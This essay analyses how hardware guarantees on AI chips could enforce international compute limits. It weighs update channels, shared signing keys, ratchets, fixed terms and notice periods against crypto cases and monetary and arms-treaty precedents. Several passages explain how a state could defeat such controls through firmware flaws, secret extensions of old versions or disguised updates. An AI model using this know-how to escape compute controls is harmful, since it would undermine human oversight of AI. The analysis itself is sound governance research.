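Yubico sells YubiKeys, small devices that prove a person's identity when they log in to an account. It makes their firmware impossible to update so that nobody can load malicious code onto a key after it leaves the factory. In September 2024, researchers at the French security firm NinjaLab revealed a flaw in a cryptographic library that the chipmaker Infineon had supplied, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years. Yubico had switched new keys to its own library that May, but the affected keys it had already sold cannot be fixed.

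Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, partly because an attacker would need physical access to the YubiKey. That requirement is much less reassuring for an AI chip, because the party with the most to gain from a flaw may own the chip and be able to study it for years. A also has little reason to replace a chip that fails to limit it, whereas the owner of a faulty YubiKey will probably want a new one.

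AI is also making flaws easier to find. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher and its Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders.

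Petrie and Aarne want key holders to sign updates with cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. HAWK was one candidate, but its designers withdrew it before anyone had deployed it. If a chip's makers had put HAWK in read-only memory, they could not have replaced it there.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to show how a flaw could upset an agreement. Each state gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to the agreement. If one breaks it, they race, with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0. A state that breaks the agreement first therefore has an expected payoff of 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times its chance of winning, which is more than 1 only if that chance is above 74 percent.

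If B can respond quickly to a breach, A's chance of winning should be close to 50 percent, so A does better by cooperating. But if A finds a flaw that frees its own chips while B's chips still enforce the limit, A's chance might rise above 74 percent, the threshold at which breaching becomes the better choice. An update could repair the flaw or release B's chips, as long as A could not block it by withholding its signature. The model is crude, and the threshold would fall to about 56 percent if winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5.

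### When the measure goes out of date

A chip can also enforce its rule perfectly after the rule has stopped serving its purpose. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure. It reflects how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions.

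Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

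Suppose A's chips had a permanent rule against training any model below a certain perplexity. A's laboratories could stop just above that limit and put their remaining effort into reinforcement learning. Every attestation would show A complying while its models became more capable in ways the rule did not measure. Changing the limit might not help much, because the problem would be using perplexity as the measure, and replacing it would probably require new code.

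A FLOP limit similarly goes out of date as algorithms improve. B would then be relying on a promise that no longer protected B, even though A had kept its exact terms.

### Where giving up control worked

The best example on the other side is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency deposits to make them hard to trace. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the code that held the deposits, through a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers.

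The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the sanctions on Tornado Cash's unchangeable code were unlawful. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and the court held that this code was not property because nobody could own or control it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

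The court did not have to trust the developers' intentions, because they no longer had any power over the code. B might want the same assurance from A. Removing the update channel would also protect A's promise against the kind of pressure Apple faced from the FBI, since forcing a company to sign an update achieves nothing if the device will not accept it.

Tornado Cash also had parts that its users could change by vote. In May 2023, an attacker exploited this update channel, using a deceptive proposal to gain control of the voting. The attacker could then take tokens from the updatable part but could not withdraw other people's deposits, because the update channel had been removed from the code that held them.

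The drawback is that Tornado Cash's developers could not stop the hackers either. A's chips also differ from a blockchain because they sit in A's own data centers, where A can unplug and replace them, while Tornado Cash's code runs on thousands of computers that its developers do not control. A permanent rule also makes more sense for a simple task like holding deposits, which did not need to change as technology advanced, than for limiting the capabilities of AI.

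### Permanent minimums and ratchets

A designer can make part of the rules permanent and leave the rest updatable. The permanent part can protect B from a looser limit, or protect the chips' owner from abusive rules.

A baseline ruleset protects the owner by permanently allowing the chip to carry out certain computations, even after its licence has expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any work on a group of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous, as long as the group's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger group. Authorities could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as running a model known to be safe. If the other key holders refused to renew A's licences, A could still use such models, which might make it more willing to accept an arrangement in which it had no veto.

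The main drawback is that nobody can reliably fix a mistake in the baseline without the owner's help. For example, an approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later. Choosing the right minimum is also difficult, because a generous one leaves A free to do a lot outside the agreed rules, while a very small one gives A little protection.

For B, the equivalent would be a permanent maximum, such as a rule that no update may raise the limit above 10^28 FLOP. This would protect B against the largest runs and still let the key holders adjust the limit below that. However, it would protect B less as algorithms improved, and a flaw in the operation counter could defeat it.

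A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction, and that direction determines which side it protects. The treaty report describes one that only allows rules to become more permissive, so owners need not fear that a later update will slow their chips or make the chips report on them. This might suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident. The first rules could ban all computing above a moderate size, and the key holders could add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But the key holders could not tighten the rules again if even small computations became dangerous, and they could not force owners to install repairs.

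The opposite ratchet, which would let the key holders lower A's limit but never raise it, would protect B. But A would have no remedy if they lowered the limit by mistake or out of malice, so it might abandon the chips, as it might if the rule were permanent.

Ratchets also work better for numbers than for code. A processor can easily check that 10^25 is less than 10^26, but would find it much harder to check that a thousand lines of new firmware, perhaps written to repair the counter, permit nothing that the old firmware blocked.

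### Commitments for a fixed term

A could instead bind its chips for two years. This would protect both sides during that time, because A could not loosen the rule and nobody else could tighten it. If A extends the commitment by a year every January, B always has at least a year's warning before the rule can change.

Without an update channel, nobody can repair a flaw in the rule until the term ends. A longer term gives B more warning but also leaves flaws in place for longer. Letting key holders install repairs sooner would reopen the update channel, and B would have to check that a repair did not loosen the limit. The treaty report suggests a similar compromise for ordinary firmware, in which early versions might each last only a month and later versions would last longer as the code proves reliable.

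A and B may each be afraid to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns binding a few of their own chips at a time. If B fails to match A's latest step, A will have bound only some of its chips.

A fixed term might also make A more willing to commit at all. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) studies a government that can adopt a permanent zero-inflation rule now or wait and decide again next year. In the paper's numerical example, a government that had to choose once and for all would adopt the rule whatever the state of the economy. But a government that can wait does so about 30 percent of the time, because the rule is painful after a large economic shock and the government can still commit later. If the variance of the shocks is 10 percent higher, it waits about 35 percent of the time.

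Since the future of AI is very uncertain, A might keep putting off a permanent limit for similar reasons. A would give up much less under a two-year limit. Haubrich and Ritter also find that when governments can drop a rule but lose something by doing so, uncertainty makes them slower to abandon a rule they already have. If that applies to AI limits, getting A to accept a modest limit first could be more useful than holding out for a permanent one.

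### Freedom within fixed bounds

The key holders might also be free to adjust the limit up to a fixed maximum. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2004) studies a similar arrangement for central banks, and considers how much freedom a bank should have if it knows things about the economy that the public does not. The bank needs no freedom if it lacks such knowledge, because society can work out the best policy just as well, but if it has such knowledge, society can usually do best by capping inflation and letting the bank choose any rate below the cap. No lower limit is needed, because the bank is always tempted to choose too much inflation.

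In the paper's main example, the bank privately learns each year which inflation rate would do the least harm, leaving unemployment aside. The figures below assume this rate is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. They follow from the paper's model but do not appear in the paper. The temptation is the unemployment rate without surprise inflation, a rate the bank would like to reduce.

| Temptation | Best cap on inflation | How often the bank can choose freely |
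|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Always |
| 0.16 | 0.375 | 75% of the time |
| 0.38 | 0.25 | 50% of the time |
| 0.66 | 0.125 | 25% of the time |
| 1 or more | 0 | Never |

When the temptation is 0.38, society's average loss is about 0.19 with the best cap, 0.22 if the bank has complete freedom, and 0.24 if it must always keep inflation at zero. Limited freedom is therefore better than either extreme, but the best amount of freedom shrinks as the temptation grows.

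The key holders might be able to set the limit on A's chips anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. This range would protect B against a much looser limit and A against a much tighter one. However, B would have to plan for runs of 10^27 FLOP, and both bounds may go out of date. Athey and colleagues would let the upper bound vary with information that everyone can observe, so it might fall automatically when public tests showed that smaller runs had become dangerous.

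Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, are less favorable to fixed bounds. In their model, inflation today depends on the inflation people expect next year, so the central bank's earlier promises matter. The best arrangement sets upper and lower bounds on inflation and moves them according to what the bank promised the year before. If the bounds cannot move, they should be so wide that they never restrict the bank. But in their main example, the bank has no standing wish to push output above its normal level. A may well have a standing wish for larger runs, so the case for a fixed upper bound is stronger for A than for their central bank.

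Athey and colleagues' result supports the critics of update channels if B fears a single decisive run, because the temptation would then be very large and the best amount of freedom might be none. But their model leaves out rare, unforeseeable events, and they think even a strict rule may need an escape clause for these. Someone has to decide when the clause applies, and B will want a say in who decides.

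## Whether several key holders bind each other

The simplest way to give B a say is to make it a key holder, so that nobody can raise A's limit without B's signature. Defenders of update channels often base their argument on such shared keys. Critics can reply that sharing the keys only creates a larger party that can release itself from the commitment. If five states can lift a limit by agreeing to, Hobbes's remark about those who are bound only to themselves seems to apply to the five as a group. Whether it applies depends on who the key holders are and what they stand to lose.

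### When one signer can hold the others to a rule

A limit is safe if every group of key holders that could raise it includes someone who would lose by the change and can't be bribed, forced or deceived. If every key holder has to sign, one such holder is enough. If only k of n have to sign, it takes n − k + 1 such holders, because with fewer, the others could supply k signatures on their own. For example, if an update needs three signatures out of five, B needs three holders who would refuse. The condition also has to cover indirect ways of raising the limit, such as an update that replaces a key holder.

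Suppose A and B are the only key holders and both must sign any change. Raising A's limit from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would benefit A by 2 units and harm B by 3. A could offer B money or trade concessions worth at most 2 to A, but B would want at least 3, so the limit would stay. If A instead gained 3 and B lost only 2, A could offer B 2.5. The limit would then rise, but B would have agreed to the change and received more than it lost. B doesn't have to trust A in either case, because the limit can't change without B's signature.

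Countries without a key are less well protected. Suppose an update would raise the limit for both rivals, A and B. Each would gain 1, while a third state without a key would lose 4 because it fears an accident in either country. A and B would both sign. Each can hold the other to the limit, but the third state can't stop them from raising it together, so the critics' objection still applies to their commitment to that state.

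Now suppose instead that five allies of A hold the keys and all five must sign. If each ally expects to use A's more capable models and gains 0.2 from the change, all five sign and B loses 3. Requiring signatures from another twenty such allies would make no difference. Even allies who dislike the change may not protect B. If each would lose 0.1, A can pay each of them 0.2, for a total of 1, and still keep half of its gain. A doesn't have to compensate B for its loss, because B has no key.

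A can spend far less if three of the five signatures are enough. It promises each ally 0.2 if that ally's signature is decisive and 0.01 if it is not. An ally who expects at least three others to sign cannot save the limit by refusing, so it gains by taking the 0.01. An ally who expects to be decisive loses 0.1 from the change but receives 0.2. Signing is therefore better for each ally, whatever the others do. When all five sign, no single signature is decisive, so A pays only 0.05 in total. This would work even if each ally stood to lose much more, as long as A promised a larger sum for a decisive signature and the allies believed it would pay. It fails if all five must sign, because every signature is then decisive and A must pay each ally in full.

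### Why a contract with an outsider can come undone

Economists have studied a similar problem since Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can commit themselves by signing a contract with someone outside the dispute. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) uses a bargaining game to show how such a contract can work and why it often doesn't. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money. The responder gets 3 from a generous offer, 1 from a stingy one, and nothing by refusing. The proposer knows the responder would rather take 1 than nothing, and so makes the stingy offer.

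The responder could sign a contract beforehand to pay an outsider a penalty of more than 1 for accepting a stingy offer. The responder would then refuse such an offer, so the proposer would have to be generous. But the outsider has no interest in the game apart from the contract. If a stingy offer comes anyway, the responder and the outsider both do better by cancelling the penalty and sharing the 1 that the responder gets for accepting. If nothing prevents this renegotiation, the proposer foresees it and makes the stingy offer, so the contract has no effect.

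An agreement between A and a friendly key holder, C, to refuse every request for a higher limit has the same weakness. When A wants the larger run, the two can cancel the agreement and split the gain. This is essentially McCallum's objection to contracts with central bankers. It has little force if the other key holder is B, because in the example with two rivals, B would lose more from cancelling the limit than A could afford to pay.

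A contract with an outsider is an even weaker commitment if rivals cannot see it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that an employer cannot commit itself through a hidden contract with an agent if everyone knows that the two could write a contract that solves the usual problems between employers and agents, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort. Roughly, a hidden contract cannot change what a rival does, so the employer and the agent may as well write whichever contract suits them best given the rival's behavior. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail in practice. When they fail, a term that the employer includes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in dealings with rivals.

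Attestation could show B who holds the keys to A's chips and how many must sign, but it couldn't show B what A had privately promised in exchange for C's signature. B would do better to judge C by what C stands to lose than by assurances about what A and C have agreed.

Private information can instead protect a commitment. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that uses a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract commits the firm to produce so much if the competitor enters that entry would be unprofitable. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both gain from producing less. If both sides know the same facts, they rewrite the contract, and the competitor enters because it expects them to. Dewatripont found that if one side knows something the other does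 not, the high output can survive, because the two may be unable to agree on a cut that both trust.

Gerratana and Koçkesen show how this can happen in the bargaining game if the outsider never learns what the proposer offered. Suppose the outsider receives 0.5 if the responder accepts and pays the responder 0.5 if the responder refuses. After a stingy offer, the responder ends up with 0.5 either way and refuses. The outsider and the responder would both gain if the outsider cut its fee to 0.2 and the responder accepted. But the outsider suspects that the offer was generous and that the responder only wants to avoid the full fee, so it rejects the new terms. The proposer therefore has to be generous. Even with an outsider who knows this little, the commitment fails in their other example, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

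C might be just as suspicious of A. Suppose A would gain 1 from a larger run. C would lose 0.2 if A used the run to find flaws in critical software and 3 if A used it to develop weapons, and C cannot tell which A intends. If C puts the chance of weapons above about 29 percent, its expected loss is more than 1, and A cannot offer enough for C's signature. C then refuses runs meant to find flaws as well as those meant to develop weapons. This protects B, which might fall behind A after either kind of run. If A let C's inspectors into its laboratories, C could sell its signature for the runs meant to find flaws, and B would lose that protection.

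These obstacles to renegotiation come from ignorance, while those in Giordani and Spagnolo come from slow political procedures. Both are less dependable than a signer who would lose more from the change than A could pay. C's suspicion, for example, lasts only until A finds a convincing way to remove it.

### Unanimous approval by major states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* defends its requirement that every approver sign on the ground that changes will then be difficult enough to reflect real agreement about a risk and not one group's political aims. It also expects major states to insist on a veto under any voting system, since the others could otherwise combine against them. A state with several votes needs n − k + 1 of them to block a change alone. (The treaty report gives n − k, which is one too few.)

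Unanimity protects B without relying on anyone else's loyalty. If a higher limit would hurt B and B can bear the consequences of refusing, A cannot get one by winning over C, D and E. The treaty report suggests that smaller states could hold one key jointly. That would protect a small state only if the bloc voted as that state wanted.

The same veto makes it hard to tighten a rule. The approver most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can become, and a larger group is more likely to include one that tolerates a lot of risk. A's promise to stay under 10^26 FLOP would then be quite credible, but a promise to lower the limit as algorithms improve would not be, because A could refuse to sign the update. B would need the reductions to be written into the original firmware.

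If the approvers cannot agree on a new version before the current one expires, every chip locks down, so A could also refuse to sign any new version until B accepted a higher limit.

Suppose a lockdown would leave A and B each worse off by 5, while the higher limit would still leave A better off by 2 and B worse off by 3. B would rather sign than suffer the lockdown. But A would be risking 5 to gain 2, so B might reasonably refuse, expecting A to back down. Refusing would no longer be safe if A had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because a lockdown would then disable A's rivals without hurting A. A could force B to sign even though B would formally keep its veto. The treaty report describes this case as particularly dangerous.

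Letting fewer approvers extend the current version prevents the lockdown but allows a different kind of cheating. In the simplest form, an extension needs only one signature. Suppose all five approvers sign version 8, which fixes a flaw in the operation counter, and A then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for a few of its data centers. The chips there cannot detect that version 8 exists, so A can keep using the flaw to exceed the limit.

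Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder and hostage-taking easier. With five approvers:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who could secretly extend an old version | Approvers who could force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to six, so no choice fully protects B against both. In a group of three that requires two signatures, any two approvers could do either. If A's only likely partner is C, requiring three signatures out of five would protect B against both, but that again depends on A having no influence over D or E.

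Keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs might avoid this trade-off, because an approver then couldn't secretly sign two conflicting versions. The details need further research. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that an approver signed an update, but that proving it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key. B would have to be sure that A had never kept another copy of the key.

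A lockdown could also be designed to do less damage. The treaty report considers separating the chips that develop new AI models from those that run existing ones. If the approvers failed to agree, the development chips would stop, but the others could still run a permanent minimum set of permitted uses. If this reduced B's loss in a lockdown from 5 to 1, B would rather accept the lockdown than lose 3 by signing, so A's threat would fail. The report suggests that an approver's power to halt development might be desirable, given how much is at stake for everyone. According to the report, the permanent minimum would probably be very difficult to build into early versions.

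### Twelve key holders and a court order

Cryptocurrency services have used shared keys for years, often to protect large sums, and several well-documented cases show how that protection can fail. One began in February 2022, when a thief took about 120,000 ether, then worth $325 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the money. Early in 2023, the thief put much of the stolen funds into two accounts on Oasis, an app for borrowing against cryptocurrency, and turned on its automatic trading feature, which gave Oasis's software control of both accounts. Any four of twelve key holders could change that software.

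On February 21, 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets, according to an Oasis statement in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). Smith uses public blockchain records to explain the retrieval in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*. Four key holders added an outsider to the list of signers for 1 hour and 53 minutes. In that time, the group switched off a delay on updates, replaced parts of the software, moved about $225 million out of the thief's accounts and restored the original software.

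The thief had borrowed about $78 million against those assets. Jump appears to have repaid that loan, for a net recovery of around $140 million, though it declined to comment.

Oasis blamed a previously unknown vulnerability in how its key holders' access worked. In a statement quoted by White, who writes a newsletter, it said that a group of friendly hackers had pointed this out on February 16. BlockSec (2023), a security company, studied the transactions and disagreed. It found that the crucial steps used powers the key holders had by design, including the power to switch off the delay. Oasis's customers had been relying on no four of those twelve people agreeing to use these powers, much as Ledger's customers had relied on the company not to issue software that exported their keys.

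None of the twelve key holders stood to lose by taking money from the thief, who had no key. A higher threshold would probably have made little difference, because the court gave its order to Oasis, and the key holders were acting for Oasis. Although most people will think the court and the key holders did the right thing, B would want to know how many key holders for A's chips a court or ministry in A could command. If they are A's companies, it may be able to command them all, but a court in A could not order B's government to sign anything.

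### Three signers who approved the wrong change

Two years later to the day, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in the largest such theft recorded up to then. The money was in a wallet that needed at least three signatures for any transaction. All the signers had good reason to refuse the transaction that emptied it, but they signed because they thought it was a routine transfer.

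Rivas, Santos and Sanz reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). The thieves got into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which made the web page that Bybit's signers used to review and approve transactions. They added code that acted only when a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction from this wallet. The code then sent a different transaction for signature while the page still displayed the original. The substitute was in effect an unauthorized update with valid signatures. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of the thieves' own, which let them take everything.

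The signers could have noticed the deception. The devices that held their keys may have shown them the real transaction, but mostly as long strings of characters, and Bybit had approved a similar-looking one in January. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved this one without checking its full details on the device. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

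All three signers relied on the same web page, so their signatures were not three separate checks. If each of three reviewers has a 10 percent chance of missing a hidden change, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. That chance can be close to 100 percent if they all rely on one tool that the attacker controls.

The key holders for A's chips could make the same mistake. They would sign a short fingerprint of the new firmware, and a person can't work out from the fingerprint what the firmware does. A could describe an update as a repair to the operation counter and hide a change that allows larger runs. B should have its own engineers read the code, build the firmware from it on B's own machines, and check that the fingerprint matches before anyone signs. If all the key holders leave this to the same contractor, A only has to deceive that contractor.

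Rivas and colleagues also suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could make ordinary transfers but not run arbitrary code. Updates to A's chips would likewise be easier to check if they could change only a single number, because a signer could see at a glance whether an update raises it from 10^26 to 10^27.

### A security council's emergency powers

A more recent case involves Arbitrum, a network that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its Security Council has twelve members, and any nine can change the network's core software immediately. On April 18, 2026, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and some of the money ended up on Arbitrum. On the night of April 20, the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

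According to the council's own account, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members temporarily added a function that let them send a transaction as though they were the thief. They used it to move the ether to an address where nobody could spend it without a further decision by Arbitrum's governance, and then restored the original software.

Most people who replied to the announcement approved, but several were uneasy. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and who can ask it to. Another person thought the episode showed emergency powers working well, since the council had only frozen the money and left its release to a wider vote.

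That vote passed with 90.96 percent support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), but by then a court had become involved. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that on May 1, a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's public forum. The lawyer's clients claimed the ether because the theft was attributed to North Korean hackers. A federal judge in New York later allowed a transfer to a wallet controlled by Aave, a lending service, on terms that preserved the claim. The order stated that people who voted for the transfer would not be violating the notice, according to index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*.

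Nine signatures out of twelve is a much stricter requirement than Oasis's four, but the council could still override the ordinary rule that only an account's owner can move its money. The higher threshold did not protect the thief because nobody on the council had a reason to refuse. An honest user might conclude that the council would never do this to them, and could well be right. B has less reason to be confident, because what counts as an emergency in A may be what B fears. If the council's members agree with A about emergencies, B would have little protection at any threshold.

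Oasis and Arbitrum both used their powers to recover stolen property, and neither case shows key holders abusing those powers. The cases also do not show how often shared keys fail, because when key holders refuse an improper request, usually nothing happens and nobody outside hears of it.

### Independence on paper and in fact

Suppose the key holders for A's chips are B, C, A's defense ministry, A's largest chip company, and a research institute that the ministry funds. Any three can raise the limit. If the ministry can give orders to the company and threaten the institute's budget, A can raise the limit alone, and a guarantee processor would still count three valid signatures from three different keys.

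The treaty report describes a similar problem with a proposal to divide each state's votes among several representatives who could vote differently. States would have an incentive to force their representatives to vote as a bloc. B should therefore count all the key holders that answer to one government as a single signer.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to see. C may be a sovereign state with its own courts and still rely on A for military protection or chips. C might refuse small requests from A for years, but this would not prove its independence to B, because A would not use its strongest threats over a small request. If A came to believe that a larger run would give it a lasting lead, it would press C much harder than before. C's interests could also change after an election, or after A offered to share its models.

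B can avoid most of this uncertainty by holding a necessary key itself. B knows its own interests better than C's, and no government in A can dismiss B's officials. B would still have to guard the key against theft, check each update on its own machines, and be able to survive a lockdown. In return for giving a rival this power over its chips, A would probably want the same veto over changes to B's rules and some assurance that A's existing AI services would keep running if B refused to renew.

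## What a delay before an update takes effect achieves

A may refuse to give B a veto over its chips. It might instead offer B a warning, by agreeing that its chips will apply a higher limit only six months after A announces it. This delay between announcing an update and the update taking effect is called a notice period. A still needs only its own key holders' signatures to raise the limit, and it can start the larger run six months later.

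The delay gives B only advance notice of the update, but this can be valuable because much of what A would gain from a breach depends on B being unprepared. The notice helps only if B can complete a useful response before the update takes effect.

### How long a rival needs

Suppose B would respond to a run of 10^27 FLOP by A with one of its own, and needs one month to decide and five more to prepare. If B's chips have no limit, six months' notice before A lifts the limit on its own chips is just enough to remove A's head start. If B's chips have the same limit and B must give the same notice before lifting it, A still has a head start.

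| Notice period | A's head start if B's chips have no limit | A's head start if B must give the same notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | None | 1 month |
| 12 months | None | 1 month |

B can prepare while its own update is waiting to take effect, but it can't announce that update until it has decided to. With a notice period of six months or more, B's update therefore takes effect a month after A's. Extending the notice period further doesn't close this gap, because it delays both updates equally.

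If A is also a key holder for B's chips, it could raise its own limit and then refuse to sign for B. B might then have to make or buy chips without guarantee processors, which takes years, so no practical notice period would give B enough time.

The two states could deal with both problems by agreeing in advance that if either raises its limit, the other's rises to the same level on the same day. B would load a copy of A's signed update into its own chips as proof and would need no further signature. This removes A's head start, but a third state that feared one large run would now face two.

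The notice period also has to start when B learns of the update. If A's chips began counting as soon as they received an update, A could load it secretly and announce nothing until the six months were over. The chips would need proof that A had published the update before they started counting. They would also need a clock that A couldn't speed up, whereas with an expiring licence the danger is that A slows the clock.

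### What a smaller head start is worth

The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that showed how a flaw could tempt A to break an agreement also shows how much a head start can matter. Neither state gains by defecting first as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and winning the race that follows a breach has a value of U(W). P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both states, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe.

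If U(W) is still 1.5, P(doom) is still 0.1, and A would have an 80 percent chance of winning by surprising B, the product is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.08, so A gains by defecting. If a notice period gave B enough time to reduce A's chance to 55 percent, the product would fall to 0.74 and A would do better to keep the agreement. The 80 and 55 percent figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how much difference six months would make in such a race.

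The delay may not be enough if A values winning more. The table gives the product for several values of U(W), with P(doom) still at 0.1.

| Value of winning, U(W) | 80% chance of winning | 55% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

If U(W) is 2.5, A gains by defecting even with only a 50 percent chance of winning, so no notice period can protect the agreement. U(W) could realistically be that high. The treaty report estimates that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued each additional piece of territory or resources as much as the last, and uses 1.5 as a compromise between that view and near indifference to further gains. A greater danger of catastrophe would make defecting less attractive. With U(W) at 2.5 and a 55 percent chance of winning, A would keep the agreement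 if P(doom) were above about 27 percent.

The report acknowledges that its model ends the agreement after any detected breach, although real states might respond to a small one with extra inspections. The model also assigns defeat no higher a value than catastrophe, although most states would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.7 instead of 0, A's expected payoff from defecting in the original example would be 1.03 even with a 55 percent chance of winning, so A would defect despite the delay.

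The model also implies that if P(doom) is high enough, a state would not defect even if it were certain to win any race that didn't end in catastrophe. The report considers this unrealistic, because a state with such a lead could slow down to make a catastrophe less likely. (The report puts this threshold at 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), which is the same only when U(W) is 2.)

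Most importantly for notice periods, the report's model is designed for secret violations. If A can open its chips' enclosures without B noticing, A never has to announce an update, and a long notice period gives it more reason to try.

### Notice in arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* points out that each side could apparently judge this for itself, since the treaty had no procedure for reviewing the decision.

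President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, and the United States left six months later. The diplomatic note, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups. Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

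The notice period probably had little to do with Russia's calm reaction. Bush had been discussing with President Putin for months the need to move beyond the treaty, and he repeated a pledge to cut deployed American nuclear warheads. The United States also still had to develop and build its missile defense, so Russia had much more than six months to prepare. By contrast, A's chips would already be in its data centers, and the notice might be the only warning B got.

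The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, but a state that leaves must give its reasons to the UN Security Council and the other members. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the drafters started from the withdrawal clause of a 1963 nuclear test ban and added the requirement to give reasons to the Council and the other members. They argue that this gave the Council a chance to act if a withdrawal threatened peace.

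North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to visit sites it had not declared. During the notice period, the Security Council called on it to admit inspectors but took no further action when it refused, because China would not agree to compel it. The delay still left time to negotiate, and after talks began, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The talks eventually led to a 1994 agreement that restrained its production of plutonium for weapons.

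In 2003, North Korea revived its 1993 withdrawal notice. It claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained, and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Bunn and Timerbaev consider its reasons inadequate under the treaty, but the Council again did nothing to stop it, partly because China and Russia wanted negotiations.

A chip could close some of these gaps. If A cancelled an update, its chips could require a full new notice period before accepting it again. They could also refuse the update unless A had kept sending B attestations throughout the notice period. But the Security Council had warning and legal authority in 1993 and still did not compel North Korea to stay. B can't count on other states to use the notice period any better, so it needs a response it can carry out alone.

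### Delaying a government's control

A delay can also work without any response from a rival if the update would take effect too late to benefit the people tempted to make it. Romer and Romer (1997), in *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, propose that elected leaders appoint trustees with long terms, who then choose the people who run the central bank. If leaders can't replace most of the trustees before the next election, they can't use the bank to create a boom in time for it. For example, if one of nine trustees leaves each year, a president with a four-year term can replace only four.

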